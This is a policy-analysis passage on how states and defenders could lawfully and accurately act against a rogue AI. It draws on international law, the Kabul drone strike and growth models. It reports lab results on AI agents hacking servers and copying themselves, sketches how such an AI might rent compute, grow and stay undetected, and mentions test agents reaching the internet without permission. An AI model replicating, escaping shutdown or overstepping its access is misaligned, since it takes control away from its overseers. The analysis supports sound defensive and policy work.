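Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's text, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril". Nobody has to be responsible for the peril, which could be a flood or a disease. The commission's commentary gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a tanker flying the Liberian flag that ran aground outside British waters in 1967 and leaked oil. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the rest of the oil, and no government protested.

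Necessity suits a rogue AI better than any other legal ground for acting unilaterally. The Tallinn Manual accepts that a state can invoke it against non-state groups, and even when the state does not know who is behind a cyber operation. On that ground, Canada could break into the servers in Chile and delete the AI without claiming that Chile had done anything wrong.

The conditions are strict, though. In *Oil Platforms* the United States asked for "a measure of discretion" in judging what self-defence required, and the court refused it. The judges have been similarly firm about necessity: in 1997 they held that Hungary could not use it to abandon a dam project with Slovakia, partly because the danger was not imminent. Canada would face several questions:

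- **Was this the only way?** If Chilean police could reach the building in ten hours and the AI needed two days to spread, Canada would have had to call the police. It would also have had to try the hosting company, which could suspend the account.
- **Would the action seriously harm Chile's essential interests, or those of other states?** Deleting one program probably would not. Disabling a data centre that ran Chile's hospitals would.
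- **Had Canada contributed to the danger?** A government that built the AI could hardly plead necessity when it escaped. It's less clear whether a government contributes by leaving a private developer unregulated.

Necessity also does not excuse a breach of the most basic rules of international law, which include the ban on aggression. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether necessity might ever justify force. Even if a plea of necessity succeeds, Canada may still owe compensation to, for example, a Chilean company whose files it deleted by mistake.

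The table compares the grounds Canada might use.

| Ground | What Canada has to show | Does it have to blame Chile? | Could it justify bombing the data centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's consent | That Chile agreed | No | Only if Chile agreed to that |
| Self-defence against Chile | An armed attack for which Chile is responsible | Yes | Yes, if necessary and proportionate |
| Self-defence against the AI | An armed attack, and that Chile is unwilling or unable to stop it | No, but lawyers dispute this ground | Possibly |
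| Countermeasures | That Chile broke an obligation, such as its duty to stop the AI | Yes | No |
| Necessity | A grave and imminent peril, and no other way to stop it | No | Probably not |

States could also act through the Security Council, which may order measures, including force, against any threat to peace, whether or not it comes from a state. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States can each veto such a decision. They might be unusually willing to agree about an AI that threatened all of them, but one of them might suspect another of having released it.

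### An attribution framework for an agent nobody commands

*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, an October 2026 paper, offers a more detailed test for AI-initiated cyber operations, with three legal levels. At the technical level, a state is responsible when forensic evidence shows that a system under the state's effective control carried out the operation. The operational level requires a record that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system. The command level requires that a commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would commit, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent unlawful ones. The paper also proposes a fourth, non-legal level, at which a parliamentary committee would review the evidence.

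Malik and colleagues apply the levels to three state operations. They rate the technical evidence on Stuxnet as strong, but no public record shows who authorised it. For Volt Typhoon, they find that the technical evidence is weak and that outsiders can't establish the chain of command. They treat NotPetya as resolved at the technical level, relying on three clues from the US indictment of Russian officers. One is the reuse of Mimikatz, the free password-stealing program that also misled analysts of Olympic Destroyer. Anyone can download Mimikatz, so its reuse should count for very little. The other two, similar file-wiping code and shared infrastructure, are better evidence.

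The standard at the command level is hard to meet even when there is a commander. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in another case, *Blaškić*, that a commander isn't liable merely for knowing of some risk that subordinates would commit crimes. The International Criminal Court's statute has a broader standard, which includes what a military commander "should have known". An AI may act so quickly that its commander gets no warning.

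The table applies the levels to two agents. One belongs to an imaginary military unit that ran its hacking tests exactly as OpenAI ran its own in the summer of 2026. The other is the rogue AI in Chile, which copied itself from a company's computers.

| Level | The military unit's agents | The rogue AI in Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Satisfied if the unit could still switch them off | Not satisfied, because no state controls it |
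| Operational | Satisfied by the unit's test records | Not satisfied, because nobody authorised this copy |
| Command | Arguable, because staff saw the agents misbehave and restarted the tests | Not satisfied, because there is no commander |

The framework works fairly well for the military unit, but it fails at all three levels for the rogue AI, even though investigators might know exactly which model is running and on which machines. A state that hid its involvement well would produce much the same result. The command level failed for Volt Typhoon because nobody could find the commander, and it fails for the rogue AI because no commander exists. The framework does not distinguish between these two cases.

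An agent can end up without a commander for ordinary reasons. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) mentions an owner who dies while the agent keeps working. It also mentions people who hide their control behind anonymous shell companies, so an agent that appears to have no owner may still have one.

Investigators would therefore need positive evidence that nobody controls the AI. The best evidence would be the operator's own records, or proof that the AI had ignored a shutdown command from the people responsible for it. Weeks of activity without a human instruction would be weaker evidence. A finding that nobody controls the AI would rule out self-defence against Chile under *Nicaragua*, unless the AI had escaped from a Chilean agency or Chile adopted its acts. It would also make Canada's request for help easier to grant, because Canada would not be accusing anyone in Chile of an attack.

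## Positive identification in military targeting and the 2021 Kabul strike

A government with a lawful ground for using force still has to pick the right target. The US military requires at least positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that a person or object is a lawful target. On 29 August 2021, a US drone team thought it had that certainty about a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul and fired a missile that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. RAND's players wanted rules of engagement for rogue AI agents, and the military's existing rules are the obvious model.

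### Eight hours of watching a car

Three days before the strike, ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, bombed the gate of Kabul airport during the American evacuation, killing 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghan civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, said at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) that his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks in the 36 hours before the strike, some of them contradictory. Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla, one of the most common cars in Kabul.

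US forces sent up to six drones to watch a compound that they believed ISIS-K planners were using. A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m., and the drones followed it for the rest of the day.

| Time | What the drone crews saw | How the team read it | What it probably was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | Two men get out at the compound and receive a bag | Contact with ISIS-K | A computer bag changing hands |
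| 9:35–11:22 a.m. | The men visit a second compound and unload bags and jugs | A match for a report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | A visit to the driver's workplace, an American aid group |
| 2:00–3:47 p.m. | Men load the boot of the car | Explosives | Water jugs |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car parks three kilometres from the airport, and a man walks up to it | A bomber and an accomplice within minutes of the gates | The driver arriving home |

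The team fired at 4:53, two minutes after the car parked. The fireball was larger than the missile alone should have caused, which seemed to confirm that the car had held explosives. Investigators later concluded that a propane tank behind the car had most likely ignited. McKenzie admitted the mistake 19 days after the strike.

He told reporters that this "was not a rushed strike" but also that his forces had lacked time to learn the driver's normal routine. Both statements can be true, because learning a routine takes days. But the team had more than seven hours to find out who occupied the second compound, and the answer might have prevented the strike.

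### What the Pentagon's review found

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people for a classified review of the Kabul strike. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) summarises his conclusions. He found no violation of law, and blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, which is the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes.

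According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Said thought the intelligence was probably sound and the failure was in linking it to one particular house and car. ISIS-K fired rockets at the airport the next day from near the first compound, which partly supports his view.

Confirmation bias can build certainty from weak evidence. Suppose, hypothetically, that the team began with a 5% suspicion of the car and then made four observations, each twice as likely with a bomber as with an innocent driver. Its confidence should have risen to about 46%. If the team instead treated each observation as five times as likely with a bomber, its confidence would have risen to 97%, because the modest errors in each step multiply.

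The teams operating the drones could send the strike cell extra context only by text chat. Video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Lt. Gen. Sami Said recommended a cross-check in which somebody asks what else the evidence could mean, Stars and Stripes (2021) reported.

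He also warned against drawing conclusions about other drone strikes from this one, which he called very unusual. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this and argues that the errors raise questions about how the whole programme identifies targets. This criticism has some merit, because planned strikes also depend on analysts interpreting video and intercepted messages, even if the analysts have more time.

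The commanders at the airport also closed its gates. This protected people there from a bomb in any car and made a mistaken strike harder to justify.

### The *Vincennes* and the three-minute decision

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had left Bandar Abbas in Iran for Dubai seven minutes earlier. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the shootdown from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

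Captain Will Rogers was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible air threat and deciding to fire. The mistake developed in four steps:

1. The crew labelled the aircraft "unknown-assumed enemy" as it left the Iranian coast.
2. An operator picked up a military identification signal and reported an F-14 fighter. The signal probably came from another aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still checking the area around the airport.
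3. An officer called out that it might be a commercial flight. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but nobody pursued the idea.
4. Another operator reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. Rogers's air-defence adviser passed this on without checking the screen in front of him.

The ship's data system showed the airliner climbing the whole time. Medical officers who advised Fogarty thought the operator might have unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, an error they called "scenario fulfillment". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system.

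The frigate USS *Sides* was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. The *Vincennes* had wrongly identified it as an F-14, but the captain of the *Sides* correctly judged it to be no threat, because an F-14 could do little to a ship and the aircraft was giving off no radar signals. His decision was easier because the aircraft wasn't heading for his ship.

The Kabul team had about 130 times as long as Rogers and made much the same mistake. Extra time helps only if somebody uses it to test the other explanation. Both decisions followed a deadly failure to stop an attack. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS *Stark* in May 1987, and the Navy then told its captains they did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. A company or government that had just lost hospitals or power stations to a rogue AI would be under similar pressure to act on the next alarm.

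### What the rules require

Neither "reasonable certainty" nor the stricter "near certainty" has an official percentage. President Obama's 2013 policy for planned strikes outside war zones required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would die. Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting* explains that President Trump's first administration reportedly lowered the requirement for the target's presence to reasonable certainty. The Kabul strike needed only reasonable certainty because commanders treated it as self-defence. McKenzie expected later strikes in Afghanistan to meet a higher standard, which he called a matter of policy.

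Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on protecting civilians in war, also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. They must warn civilians if circumstances allow. The United States has not ratified the treaty but accepts many of its rules as custom.

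Under the treaty, attackers must also treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The Pentagon used to maintain in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained no such presumption, as Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) recounts. The 2023 revision reversed this position. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* had started from the opposite presumption.

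The change may have little effect in practice. Commanders may still attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions to verify the target, according to the passage quoted by the Lieber Institute. The presumption probably would not have saved the people in Kabul, because the team believed it had eight hours of evidence to the contrary.

Written rules also depend on the people who apply them. The Hill reported in 2025 that the Trump administration had loosened its limits on air strikes and fired senior military lawyers. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also abolished teams meant to limit harm to civilians.

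### Who the target is and what it is doing

American forces can attack on two grounds, which the US Army's *Operational Law Handbook* (2020) calls status and conduct. Status is about who the target is. Once an authorised official declares a group hostile, soldiers may attack its members even if they are doing nothing threatening, unless they are surrendering or too badly hurt to fight.

Conduct-based targeting depends on what the target is doing, so soldiers don't need to know who it is. They may respond to a hostile act, meaning an attack or other use of force, or to hostile intent, meaning the threat of imminent force. "Imminent" doesn't necessarily mean immediate. Soldiers should try to calm the situation if time allows, and should use no more force than a decisive response requires.

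The team based the Kabul strike on the driver's conduct, so it did not need his name. With his name, the team could have learned that he worked for an American aid group and had applied to move to the United States, as reported in Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike*. A strike based on conduct does not require knowing the target's identity, but that knowledge can show that an apparent threat is harmless.

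### Applying the rules to a suspected AI

Suppose a military cyber unit suspects that a workload, the set of programs one customer runs on rented machines, is a rogue AI. It could target by status, declaring a particular model hostile. But if 10,000 copies of that model are running and ten have escaped control, a copy identified only by its model has a 0.1% chance of being one of the ten. Status works better for a stolen model that the developer never released, since nobody outside the developer should be running it.

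Conduct is a more natural ground for acting against a suspected rogue AI. The handbook defines hostile intent as a threat, so a commander would not have to prove that the AI or any person has intentions. American warrants for computer crime, by contrast, usually depend on a person's intent. The table gives a plausible reading of the military definitions.

| What the workload does | Does it meet the definitions? | A possible innocent explanation |
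|---|---|---|
| Shuts down a power station's equipment | Yes, a hostile act | An operator's faulty software |
| Wipes a hospital's records | Probably a hostile act | A botched update |
| Plants code in a water plant's controls | Arguably hostile intent | An authorised security test |
| Steals passwords or unpublished data | Probably not | An authorised security test |
| Copies itself to another server | Not by itself | An ordinary backup |

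The AI intrusions of 2026 mostly resembled the fourth row. If an AI spread quietly before doing damage, soldiers might therefore have no grounds to use force until it was on many machines. A cloud provider could suspend the account much earlier.

Anyone who shuts down the workload also has to know what else is on the machine. One physical server may run programs for dozens of customers, such as a hospital's records system or a shop's card payments. Other customers' programs are easy to miss, as the child in Kabul was, and a hospital may depend on a server through a supplier without knowing it. The provider's customer list is the best first check. Stopping only the suspected workload, rather than cutting the building's power, would leave the others running.

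### Mistakes that can be undone

The Kabul strike was irreversible, and so was the harm the team feared from a real bomber, but defenders against an AI have more choices than the team did.

| Mistake | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|
| Pausing an innocent workload | Mostly, if its memory is saved and the pause is short |
| Cutting an innocent server's connections | Mostly, though customers lose the time |
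| Deleting an innocent customer's files | Only with a good backup |
| Bombing the wrong data centre | No |
| Leaving a rogue AI running | Not once it has copied itself out of reach |

As in the model by Baliga and colleagues, a less harmful response needs less proof. If removing the AI is worth 100 units, wiping an innocent server does 200 units of harm and pausing it for an hour does 5, the defender should be about 67% sure before wiping the server but only about 5% sure before pausing it. The pause gives the defender time to find out whether wiping is justified.

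Whether a pause is reversible depends on who relies on the machine and how long the pause lasts. An online shop that goes down for an hour loses some sales, but a patient could die if a monitoring system is down for that long. A payment system might recover easily from an hour's outage, but a week's outage could leave people without wages. Defenders would need to learn these limits in advance, because they will not have time during an emergency.

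### Copies, confirmation and control

Military targeting rules assume that destroying the target ends the threat from it, but an AI can have copies running elsewhere. If an AI is running on 12 servers and defenders have an independent 90% chance of finding each copy, they have only about a 28% chance of finding them all. Shutting down the first copy may also warn the others, so it is usually better to pause every known copy at once.

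Confirming the result is also harder with an AI. In Kabul, the bodies, the wrecked car and the driver's relatives and colleagues eventually exposed the mistake, but a wiped server leaves no comparable evidence. If the hostile traffic stops, the defenders may have deleted the AI, or it may have moved. If the traffic continues, they may have deleted the wrong program or only one of several copies. The fireball in Kabul shows how easily people can mistake a side effect for proof. Saving a copy of the machine before wiping it would let investigators check later, if they store and run the copy only on machines with no network connection.

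If the machine's owner refuses to help and nobody can break in remotely, the military may have to cut off the building or destroy it. A commander would then have to make much the same judgement as in Kabul, about a building that also holds other customers' systems.

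## What a delay is worth to an AI that is growing

If the AI is still on the same server after a month of checking, defenders have lost little by waiting. But if the number of machines it runs on doubles every week, it will be on about 20 times as many by then. How much a delay hurts defenders therefore depends on how fast the AI grows and on what they can do before they know who is responsible.

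### The doubling model

The simplest model needs only the AI's resources at the start, *R*₀, and the number of days it takes to double them, *d*. Resources could mean servers, working copies or money. After a delay of *T* days the AI has

*R* = *R*₀ × 2^(*T*/*d*).

The table applies this to three delays from earlier cases: the 11 days from the first recorded action against Hugging Face until OpenAI made the connection, the 84 days before Services Australia read OpenAI's email, and the 233 days before the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya. Each figure is how many times larger an AI would be after the delay. The doubling times are only illustrations, and none of those attackers was growing in this way.

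| Delay | Doubles every 120 days | Doubles every 30 days | Doubles every 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 1.07 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 84 days | 1.6 | 7 | 4,096 |
| 233 days | 3.8 | 218 | 10 billion |

If the AI doubles in size every 120 days, even the longest delay leaves it less than four times as large. If it doubles every 30 days, cutting the delay from 233 days to 11 means it grows to 1.3 times its starting size instead of 218 times.

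The last figure is impossible, because an AI that started on one server would need more than one server for every person alive. Growth has to level off as the AI runs out of machines it can reach. A common way to model this is to let growth slow in proportion to the share of those machines that the AI already holds. If the ceiling is *K* machines, then

*R* = *K* / (1 + (*K*/*R*₀ − 1) × 2^(−*T*/*d*)).

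An AI that starts on ten servers, doubles every week at first and can reach at most 100,000 would have about 29,000 after 84 days, compared with 41,000 in the simple model. It would hold half the available machines by day 93 and 99% of them by day 140. A defender who finished on day 233 would face an AI of almost the same size as one who finished on day 140, so once attribution is very late, months of further delay would not make the AI much larger.

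### Removing machines without knowing whose they are

Culprit-neutral measures change the calculation because they take machines away from the AI while attribution is still going on. Let the AI add a fraction *g* of its machines each day and let defenders remove a fraction *c*. Its resources are then

*R* = *R*₀ × e^((*g* − *c*)*T*).

An AI that doubles every *d* days has a growth rate *g* of about 0.69/*d*. This is 0.6% a day for a doubling time of 120 days, 2.3% for 30 days and 9.9% for seven days. The next table shows an AI that would double every 30 days if left alone.

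| Share of its machines that defenders remove each day | Size after 84 days, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| None | 7 times |
| 1.2% | 2.6 times |
| 2.1% | 1.2 times |
| 2.3% | The same |
| 3.5% | 0.4 times |

Once *c* reaches *g*, delay no longer helps the AI grow. It would be no bigger whether defenders took 84 days or 233 to identify the operator. Suspending accounts and disconnecting machines raise *c*, while patching mostly lowers *g* by closing ways into new machines. Either approach works, because the AI's growth depends only on the difference between the two rates.

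Defenders can't aim any of this at an intruder they haven't noticed. During the detection delay *c* is close to zero, although routine patching and expiring passwords will remove a few machines by accident. If *D* is the detection delay and *A* is the time spent on attribution and authorisation, the formula becomes

*R* = *R*₀ × e^(*gD* + (*g* − *c*)*A*).

A day of detection delay therefore lets an AI grow more than a day of attribution delay does, provided defenders do something to limit its growth between noticing it and attributing it. Suppose the defenders in the three earlier cases had faced an AI that doubled every 30 days, and had stopped its growth as soon as they noticed it. NotPetya's victims noticed the attack within hours, so the AI would have grown very little during the 233 days before attribution. Hugging Face took about four of its 11 days to notice, so the AI would have grown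 by about 10%. Services Australia noticed nothing for 84 days, so the AI would have grown to about seven times its original size.

Some detection delays are longer than that. After disclosing three intrusions by its Claude models, Anthropic found a fourth in August 2026 that dated from January. Its first search had missed the records. An AI that doubled every 30 days and went unnoticed for seven months would be about 128 times as large by the time it was found.

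The formula also assumes that the rate of removal rises with the AI's size, which may overestimate the defenders. A team that can clean 30 machines a day will shrink an AI that is on 1,000 machines and adding 23 a day, but not the same AI on 2,000 machines, when it adds 46 a day. Growth matches removal at about 1,300 machines, and an AI that starts on 500 and is left alone passes that point after 41 days.

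### When more copies make each attempt easier

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), of Harvard University and NTT Research, reach the same kind of threshold by a different route. *Ecology of AI Agents* treats AI agents as a population that grows by breaking into computers and shrinks when defenders shut agents down. An attempt to add agents takes a time *τ* and succeeds with probability *q*, a success adds *κ* agents on average, and a fraction *μ* of the population is lost during the attempt. If the agents work separately, the result is the same as above, and the population grows only if *κq* is greater than *μ*, regardless of its size.

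Size does matter if the agents cooperate, because a larger group can search more ways in and share what it finds. Crawley and Tanaka write the group's chance of success as

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*β*),

where *N* is the size of the group, *p*₀ is the success rate of a tested group of size *N*₀, and *β* measures how much cooperation helps. Growth now begins when *p*(*N*) passes *μ*/*κ*. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and need 20% to replace their losses, so a group of that size shrinks. With a *β* of 0.035, a group of more than about 463 grows, even though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists know the pattern from animals that survive only in large enough groups.

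A delay in detection could let the AI cross this threshold. If, in the example, each attempt takes a day and a success lets every agent add one more, 16 agents left alone would pass 463 in about 23 days. Defenders who started before then would shrink the group by removing a fifth of the agents each day, but the same effort started a week later would fail.

The example's numbers are hypothetical, and Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory. The model doesn't establish whether any existing group of agents is near such a threshold, and there is little evidence to settle the question. OpenAI's published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents, although the company has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. The model also keeps losses at a constant share of the population, though larger groups may well be easier to find.

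### How fast an AI might really grow

People have worried about this kind of growth for some years. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes a loop that researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere set out in 2023, in which an AI earns money, buys resources and runs more copies of itself, which earn more money. In 2024, METR analyzed "rogue replication", in which AI agents gather resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct threat.

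AI companies have since given replication less weight in their safety rules. Anthropic's policy first listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. The company reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a model's release.

Models got better at the steps needed for self-replication between early 2023 and summer 2025. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simplified versions of these steps, such as renting a server or passing an identity check. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. They were best at obtaining computing power and money, and weaker at copying themselves onto a machine and staying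 there. AISI thought them unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

The copying step has since become easier, at least in the laboratory. Palisade Research told AI agents to break into a server, steal its login details and set up a working copy of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 81%. Both copied an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, since they had no access to their own weights. One of Alibaba's smaller models copied itself in 33% of attempts. These rates exclude runs in which a model refused the task.

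Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to set up. In one run, a model copied itself from Canada to the United States, then to Finland and India, in two hours and 41 minutes, breaking in through a different kind of flaw each time. Nobody intervened after the first instruction.

That run shows that such a chain is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often one would succeed. In separate tests, a larger Alibaba model succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first server, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one try, about one chain in 1,000 would get through all three. An AI could try again, but more attempts could make it easier to detect.

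Palisade also built a simulator that chains the measured times and success rates together and assumes an endless supply of targets. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the simulator produced 13,000 copies of Opus in 12 hours, which works out at a doubling every 53 minutes. The researchers call this an upper limit. The test servers each had one easy flaw and no defences, and the agents knew which machine to attack. A real target would also need a powerful GPU, and few servers on the internet have one. Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck.

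### What the AI could buy

An AI that can't steal enough machines could rent them. Air and colleagues put the rent for an A100, a data-centre GPU that can run the smaller Alibaba model, at $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50, a copy costs $1,080 for 30 days. If it earns twice that in the same period, it can pay the next month's rent for two copies, and the fleet doubles every 30 days. The same arithmetic gives the income each of the doubling times would require.

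| Doubling time | What each copy must earn in 30 days |
|---|---|
| 120 days | About $1,280 |
| 30 days | $2,160 |
| 7 days | About $21,000 |

A competent freelance programmer could earn the first two sums, so an AI that could find steady online work might plausibly grow at those rates. The last sum is about $250,000 a year for each copy. A fleet that started with one copy and kept growing at the last rate for 84 days would have to take in about $86 million a month. Long before then, its copies would be competing for the same customers or victims.

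Crime can also bring in a large sum at once, which a doubling time doesn't describe. The thieves who robbed Bybit laundered about $160 million within two days. At $1.50 an hour for each A100, that is enough to run about 12,000 copies for a year, with one copy per chip. But renting that many chips without attracting attention would be hard, and a model small enough to fit on one chip is less likely to carry out such a theft. The most capable models need far more hardware for each copy.

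None of this shows that an AI would try to replicate. The models in Palisade's tests were following instructions, and Air and colleagues accept that current systems may have no lasting drive to replicate. Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents to automate known hacking techniques. The same growth formula would apply to a criminal's self-copying agent, but finding the operator would be more useful, because the operator might be able to stop it.

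### Growing fast, hiding and acting once

The doubling table treats the delay and the growth rate as independent, but they probably aren't, because fast growth attracts notice. Copying the larger Alibaba model involves moving about 119 gigabytes of data, starting up GPUs and scanning networks, all of which a company could detect. But AI companies do much the same things every day, and the agents in Palisade's tests didn't always transfer the files in the same way.

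If every new machine has a 1% chance of exposing the AI, the chance of discovery passes 50% after 69 new machines, however fast the AI grows. An AI that starts on ten machines and doubles weekly reaches that point in 21 days. One that doubles every 30 days takes 89 days, and one that doubles every 120 days takes almost a year. On these assumptions, an AI that doubled weekly would be very unlikely to stay unnoticed for the 84 days in the table. Hiding more carefully would lower the risk from each machine but would also slow the AI's growth.

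Fast growth still helps the AI after it is discovered, because defenders must remove 9.9% of its machines each day just to keep up with weekly doubling. Defenders also have to act on what they notice. Around 26 May, OpenAI's staff saw their agents reaching the internet without permission, but the agents kept running for most of the next eight weeks, so noticing them did little to raise *c*.

An AI's danger also grows more slowly than its number of copies. In Crawley and Tanaka's formula, with the same *β*, if a single agent succeeds 10% of the time, 4,096 agents working together would succeed about 33% of the time. The larger group could attack many more places at once, but its chance of success against any one well-defended target would only about triple.

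A single act that needs no growth may also cause harm, as when NotPetya disabled Maersk's computers within hours. If an AI stays the same size and has a 1% chance each day of doing something disastrous, the chance that it has done so is about 10% after 11 days, 57% after 84 and 90% after 233. Holding *c* equal to *g* would not reduce this risk, since the AI would still be able to act. For such an AI, the number of machines it has matters less than whether any of them can reach something critical.

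### The cost of shutting down the wrong system

Since waiting can be expensive, a defender may be tempted to shut down anything suspicious. The retaliation threshold of Baliga and colleagues, in a slightly different form, shows when that would be justified. If shutting down an innocent system costs *W* and shutting down a guilty one avoids a loss of *L*, the defender should be surer of its guilt than the break-even probability,

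*p** = *W* / (*W* + *L*).

The growth model adds a way to estimate *L*. Suppose ten servers may be running a rogue AI. Shutting them down costs their owners $50,000 if none of them is running one. The alternative is to investigate for 30 days, and each additional machine the AI takes over in that time costs $5,000 to clean. These dollar amounts are invented.

| Doubling time | Machines added in 30 days | Loss avoided | Break-even probability |
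|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 1.9 | $9,500 | 84% |
| 30 days | 10 | $50,000 | 50% |
| 7 days | 185 | $925,000 | 5% |

The evidence against the servers is the same in every row. A defender who believes the AI doubles every week can justify a shutdown on a 5% suspicion, while one who believes it doubles every 120 days should want something close to clear and convincing evidence. Nobody has measured the doubling time of a real rogue AI, so an official who wanted a shutdown, or an AI developer that wanted to prevent one, could get almost any threshold by choosing the growth rate.

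Acting at exactly 5% means shutting down 18 or 19 innocent groups of servers for every guilty one. The expected benefit equals the expected harm at that threshold, but the owners of the innocent servers are harmed for a benefit that goes mostly to other people, which is a reason to compensate them. Several shutdowns together may also do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. Closing one clinic for a day is a nuisance if patients can go to the next one, but much worse if the defender has closed that too.

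Culprit-neutral measures also ease this problem. If blocking and patching already hold *c* equal to *g*, the AI adds no machines during the 30 days, so the loss avoided falls to zero and growth is no reason to shut down the ten servers without proof. The risk of a single disastrous act might still be a reason to do so.

Waiting 30 days is also rarely the only alternative to a shutdown. The defender could pause the servers, which requires less proof, or check them quickly. If a day's work would settle whether the suspicion is correct, a defender who is 50% sure would avoid an expected $25,000 loss from a mistaken shutdown by checking first. If the AI doubles every week, the day's delay would cost about $2,600 in expected growth. In this example, the check stops being worthwhile only if the AI doubles in less than a day.
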